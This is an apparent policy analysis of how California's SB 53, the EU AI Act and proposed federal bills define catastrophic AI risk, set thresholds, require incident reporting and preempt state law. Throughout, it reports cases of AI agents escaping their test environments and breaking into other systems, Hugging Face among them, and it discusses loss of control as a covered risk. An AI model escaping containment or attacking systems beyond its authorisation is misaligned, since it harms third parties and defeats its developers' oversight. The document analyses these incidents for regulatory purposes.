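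Under these laws, the state does not have to meet SB 53's harm definition. It could win on unfair competition by showing that OpenAI misled its customers about safety, without showing any connection to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. To prove a public nuisance, it has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the community shares. The office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), emphasizes the cost to the public of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. SB 53's definition does not count a cost like this, which is spread in small amounts across everyone who uses a computer network.

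*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also fears much larger dangers, with rogue agents interfering with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. Interference with any of these could plausibly cause harm above SB 53's thresholds. In this suit, though, these dangers help explain why the testing was unreasonable, and the state doesn't have to estimate how likely they are to harm more than 50 people.

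The Unfair Competition Law also has a lower maximum penalty, at $2,500 per violation compared with $1 million under SB 53. But courts have often counted a separate violation for each person misled, so penalties for misleading 400 customers could reach $1 million. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 by itself provides only for civil penalties in a case like this.

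The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its introduction uses this allegation to support the claim that OpenAI misled the public when it promised close monitoring and secure test environments. Such a failure could violate SB 53 only if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. The introduction doesn't identify the policies, so they could be part of that framework or purely internal.

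The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is true, the Attorney General had trouble getting information about the 80 incidents even with subpoenas.

OpenAI disputes this account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, and worked constructively with the Attorney General's Office. His point about other labs is a reasonable one about fairness, but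 it is a weak defense against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

The case was still at its earliest stage in late November, and the state's allegations remain unproven. Bonta repeated the main ones in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served with a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

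### The break-in under EU law

The EU's reporting rules cover much smaller harms than California's, but the break-in doesn't clearly meet them either. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. No one has reported any deaths or serious harm to health, and Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure in the Act's sense. Property damage counts only if it is serious, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

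Personal data provides the strongest argument for a duty to report. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the attack had exposed data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. The alleged attacks on foreign health databases might be easier to classify if any of those databases held records of people in the EU.

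OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. The break-in fits that description much better than it fits the Act's list of outcomes. OpenAI could object that the Act's own definition excludes such breaches, as a company whose model weights were stolen might. Even if that objection succeeded, the Code might require OpenAI to update its Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol, because an escape from a test environment weakens any argument that the model is under control.

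A more basic objection is that the Act doesn't cover this kind of testing at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion applies to the tests, The Next Web reported in October. The argument is strongest for the unreleased model and much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU.

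The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did end up acting outside a laboratory, but OpenAI never intended to test anything on Hugging Face. The European Commission could argue instead that the exclusion protects the experiment but not a resulting attack on another company. It could also point out that some duties begin before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission when a model passes the computing threshold. That duty would be hard to explain if the exclusion covered everything before release.

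The Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, a few weeks after the break-in, so it may be easier for the Commission to act on what OpenAI did afterward, such as any failure to report the incident or fix the weaknesses that allowed it.

By mid-October, the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had disclosed that its own agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

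The Commission could find a violation without showing that the break-in was a serious incident, because the Act has separate duties to control systemic risks and keep models secure. The lack of casualties wouldn't exclude the break-in from the Code's category of loss of control. OpenAI could still argue that the Act doesn't apply to research.

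## Arguments over which definition the law should use

Under SB 53, the state defines the harm and companies set the thresholds. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, policy groups and members of Congress proposed changes to this arrangement. Few asked for different harm figures. They disagreed mainly about who should decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, and on what evidence.

### Fixing the harm in law

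The case for California's approach has three premises:

1. The law puts special duties on a few companies because their models could cause mass harm to the public, so the law should define that harm.
2. Tests of what a model can do go out of date faster than legislatures can rewrite statutes.
3. Developers know more than anyone else about their models and how to test them.

If all three are true, the statute should define the harm and let developers set the thresholds and revise them.

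The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* similarly argues that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its more advanced weapons threshold, which shows how quickly a rule could become dated. If California had copied the March 2025 wording into its statute, developers would still be testing for uplift to moderately resourced states.

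In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic went further and urged lawmakers to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of deciding in advance what precautions companies should take. Such a law would hardly need capability thresholds, because a court could determine the number of casualties afterward.

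The main objection is that nobody can observe the harm before a model's release, so the decision depends on a test chosen by the company that wants to release the model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 would let a company announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. If a company found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law would require it to reduce the risk only if it had promised to in its own framework.

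Defenders can reply that such a company would have to disclose its indifference publicly, and that customers, journalists and lawmakers could respond. They can also defend SB 53 without treating it as finished. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

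The third premise is the weakest. A developer may have the expertise to know where a threshold belongs, but it also loses money if it sets the threshold low. The first two premises are good reasons to define the harm in the statute and keep detailed tests out of it, but they don't justify letting the company choose its test unchecked.

### Writing capabilities into law

The rival argument is that the law should attach its duties to capabilities, perhaps with a description of the people a model would help. A law against catastrophes has to work before they happen, when an inspector can check what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, but can't count casualties. The EU's Code of Practice partly takes this approach by requiring capability tiers for its four specified risks. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also did so in part, by defining "dangerous capability" separately.

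The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, has defended a narrower version. In comments to the expert group that advised California, it called computing thresholds "an excellent initial filter" for choosing which models a law covers, and capability evaluations "a particularly promising complement". LawAI suggested judging a definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it adapts to change.

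A computing-power threshold is clear, but it tracks risk poorly once small models become dangerous. An actor threshold tracks risk more closely, but a company could evade it more easily by recruiting weak volunteers for its uplift trial or giving them too little time. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals to governments, Anthropic (2026) kept a computing threshold for the present but said a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

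A statute that specifies a type of actor leaves out everyone else. A law limited to people with basic technical training would not have covered the trained microbiologists from the earlier example or the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer that notices such a gap can rewrite its policy in a week, but closing the gap in a statute would require the legislature to act.

A capability definition doesn't have to name an actor, though, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't. Leaving the actor out works well for hacking but less well for biological weapons, where the same answer could be useless to one person and decisive for another. Lawmakers could list several kinds of actor, but a longer list would become outdated sooner.

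LawAI proposes designating a capable body to update outdated definitions and giving it the necessary information and expertise. I think this is right, but it is a significant concession, because the legislature would no longer write the capabilities into the definitions itself.

### Giving the thresholds to a regulator or licensed evaluators

One argument is that lawmakers should define the harm and let an expert agency, or private evaluators it licenses, set minimum standards for companies' thresholds and check the results. Companies know enough to set thresholds but have a stake in where they are set, and legislatures have the authority but move slowly. An agency or licensed evaluators could have the necessary knowledge without that conflict of interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting that builds on the best practices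 in companies' own commitments.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress, takes roughly this approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Developers would still identify their own risk thresholds, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for their frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to report at least every six months on whether their protections were adequate. This requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

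The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. SB 53 has no similar test. An evaluator who took the bill's definition literally would need uncertain estimates of attack rates and death tolls, and would have to weigh them against benefits such as faster drug research. The bill leaves evaluators to propose their methods when they apply for a license.

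Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can do the work in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Testing would therefore be mandatory in practice only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

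Another difficulty is that private evaluators and state agencies may never see what intelligence agencies know about potential attackers. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead when serious national security concerns arise, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to do so.

The Institute for Security and Technology partly answers the concern about capacity by suggesting that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment might be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. A federal agency could address the concern about secrecy by keeping its estimates of attackers classified and publishing only the resulting threshold. Outsiders would then have to take the reasoning on trust, as they already do with much of what developers redact.

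The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Even Anthropic, which can pay more than most governments, relied on very few experts to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. A regulator would probably have to start by checking the companies' tests and run its own only for the most dangerous capabilities.

In its 2026 session, California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognized framework for AI auditing that includes independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws. Better auditing helps answer the complaint that nobody verifies what companies say. It doesn't by itself make their thresholds stricter, because an auditor may correctly find that a company complied with a weak framework.

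### A lower bar for reporting incidents

The law can reasonably require companies to report events much smaller than the harms that would justify blocking a model, because stopping a release can cost a company a great deal of money and a short report costs very little. Arnold and Llerena call the threshold in the state laws "exceptionally high" for a duty that costs so little. If companies report only mass casualties, the government will learn little beyond what the press has already covered.

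They propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also add a broader requirement to report information likely to change how the government or the public understands the risk, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. Lawmakers could keep the narrow categories in today's laws for more burdensome disclosures.

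The broad trigger is vague, and a company could misjudge in good faith which strange test results would change a regulator's mind. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency the power to refine the list. To keep costs down, they suggest periodic reports on unreleased models, and a brief first notice when a full report would interfere with responding to an incident. They also want minimum requirements for risk assessments, since a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason to make them less thorough.

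The same reasoning has come up in Europe, where a company could dispute whether the AI Act covers a cybersecurity breach that causes no further harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* supports the European Commission's inclusion of such breaches, because incident reports are meant to narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know.

OpenAI made a more limited request on August 21, 2026, a month after it revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger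 cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

OpenAI's definition contains no casualty or dollar figure, and the word "could" means that the attack wouldn't have to succeed. But it covers only attacks on third parties, so it would exclude agents that took over their own developer's research systems. It would also exclude a model that shut down a hospital network without touching confidential data.

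OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and one chief executive, Darren Kimura, suggested that smaller competitors might struggle to afford the new safeguards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His concern is a reason to limit the monitoring duty to large developers, but it is a weak argument against the reporting duty, which is cheap for everyone. OpenAI's request for more regulation also came ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left almost no time to act on it in 2026.

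The FRONTIER Act would go further than OpenAI on reporting. Any loss of control over a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights would count as a critical safety incident, even without an injury, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so the under secretary would probably have to explain whether it includes an agent that briefly ignores an instruction. Anthropic's June proposals would have dropped the injury requirement for stolen weights but kept it for loss of control, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might still have gone unreported.

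### Covered risks in the federal proposals

The federal proposals mostly keep California's harm figures and change how the harm must come about. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an earlier draft from June 2026, also largely followed the state definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On October 16, Politico published a confidential version of Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's test for blocking a model.

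| Text | Harm | How the harm must arise | Main use of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control | Deciding what developers assess and disclose |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | "Significant death, injury, or damage", in line with SB 53 | Priority for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research | Testing and disclosure, with options for blocking models |
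| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Same figures as SB 53 | As in SB 53, but with cyber weapons added and no expert-level test | Disclosure, outside assessment and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Same figures as SB 53 | A bioweapon, escape from control or a cyberattack | Deciding when a court may block a model |

The bill's addition of cyber weapons would close the largest gap in SB 53. The bill would probably cover the earlier example of a gang's $2 billion attack on a power company. It doesn't define "cyber weapon", but code written to disable a power company's systems is a clear example.

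The FRONTIER Act also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". With this change, the disputed meaning of "expert-level" no longer determines whether a model that helps only trained microbiologists could pose a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude information that is publicly accessible from a source *other than* a foundation model, so a developer can't cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. But the FRONTIER Act's new phrase about assistance has no such limit. Once one company has released a model that helps with nerve agents, another developer could argue that the same help from its own model is already publicly available. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to avoid this race to the bottom. Congress could prevent this argument by repeating the words "from a source other than a foundation model" in the new phrase.

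Both federal bills also use the harm figures to limit when the government can stop a model, which California's law does not do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", at first for up to 45 days. The bill's definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but the attack itself could presumably be a year away.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the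 court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft also had no licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That restriction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advances.

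Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the harm figures as "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", but added that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him and replies that the figures were always a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. California's lawmakers chose the figures for a disclosure law, and nobody has explained why the same figures suit a power to halt a release.

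### What federal override would do to the state figures

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. Trahan says the purpose is to give developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

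Federal law would use the same figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but the states could no longer change them for these duties. New York's and Illinois's yearly reports could still recommend a threshold of 20 casualties, but their legislatures couldn't act on the advice. The bill would let the under secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not change the harm figures. Only Congress could change those, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change.

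The bill wouldn't override state laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers, so California could still sue a developer for unfair competition or public nuisance, as it has sued OpenAI. SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which has its own copy of the harm figures, might also survive, because the override covers developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports but doesn't mention retaliation against employees.

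Losing SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be more serious. The federal version prohibits only false or misleading statements that a developer knowingly makes in a model's transparency report, so it would not cover a misleading blog post or speech.

The bill's timing is also a problem. The override clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up an incident reporting system. Read literally, the bill could leave several months in which neither California nor the federal government could enforce these duties. A sentence delaying the override until the federal duties began would solve this.

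The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state frontier laws. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its override of state laws has no expiry date.

Anthropic's draft treated state law much as the FRONTIER Act does, but would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, as Hashim reports. This went well beyond Anthropic's June framework, where it said Congress should override state law only if the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures it had proposed. After the leak, Cimino promised to revise the wording.

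On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the override clause had been too broad and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Under a federal minimum, California could lower its threshold to 20 casualties or require reports of every escaped agent.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but a new bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
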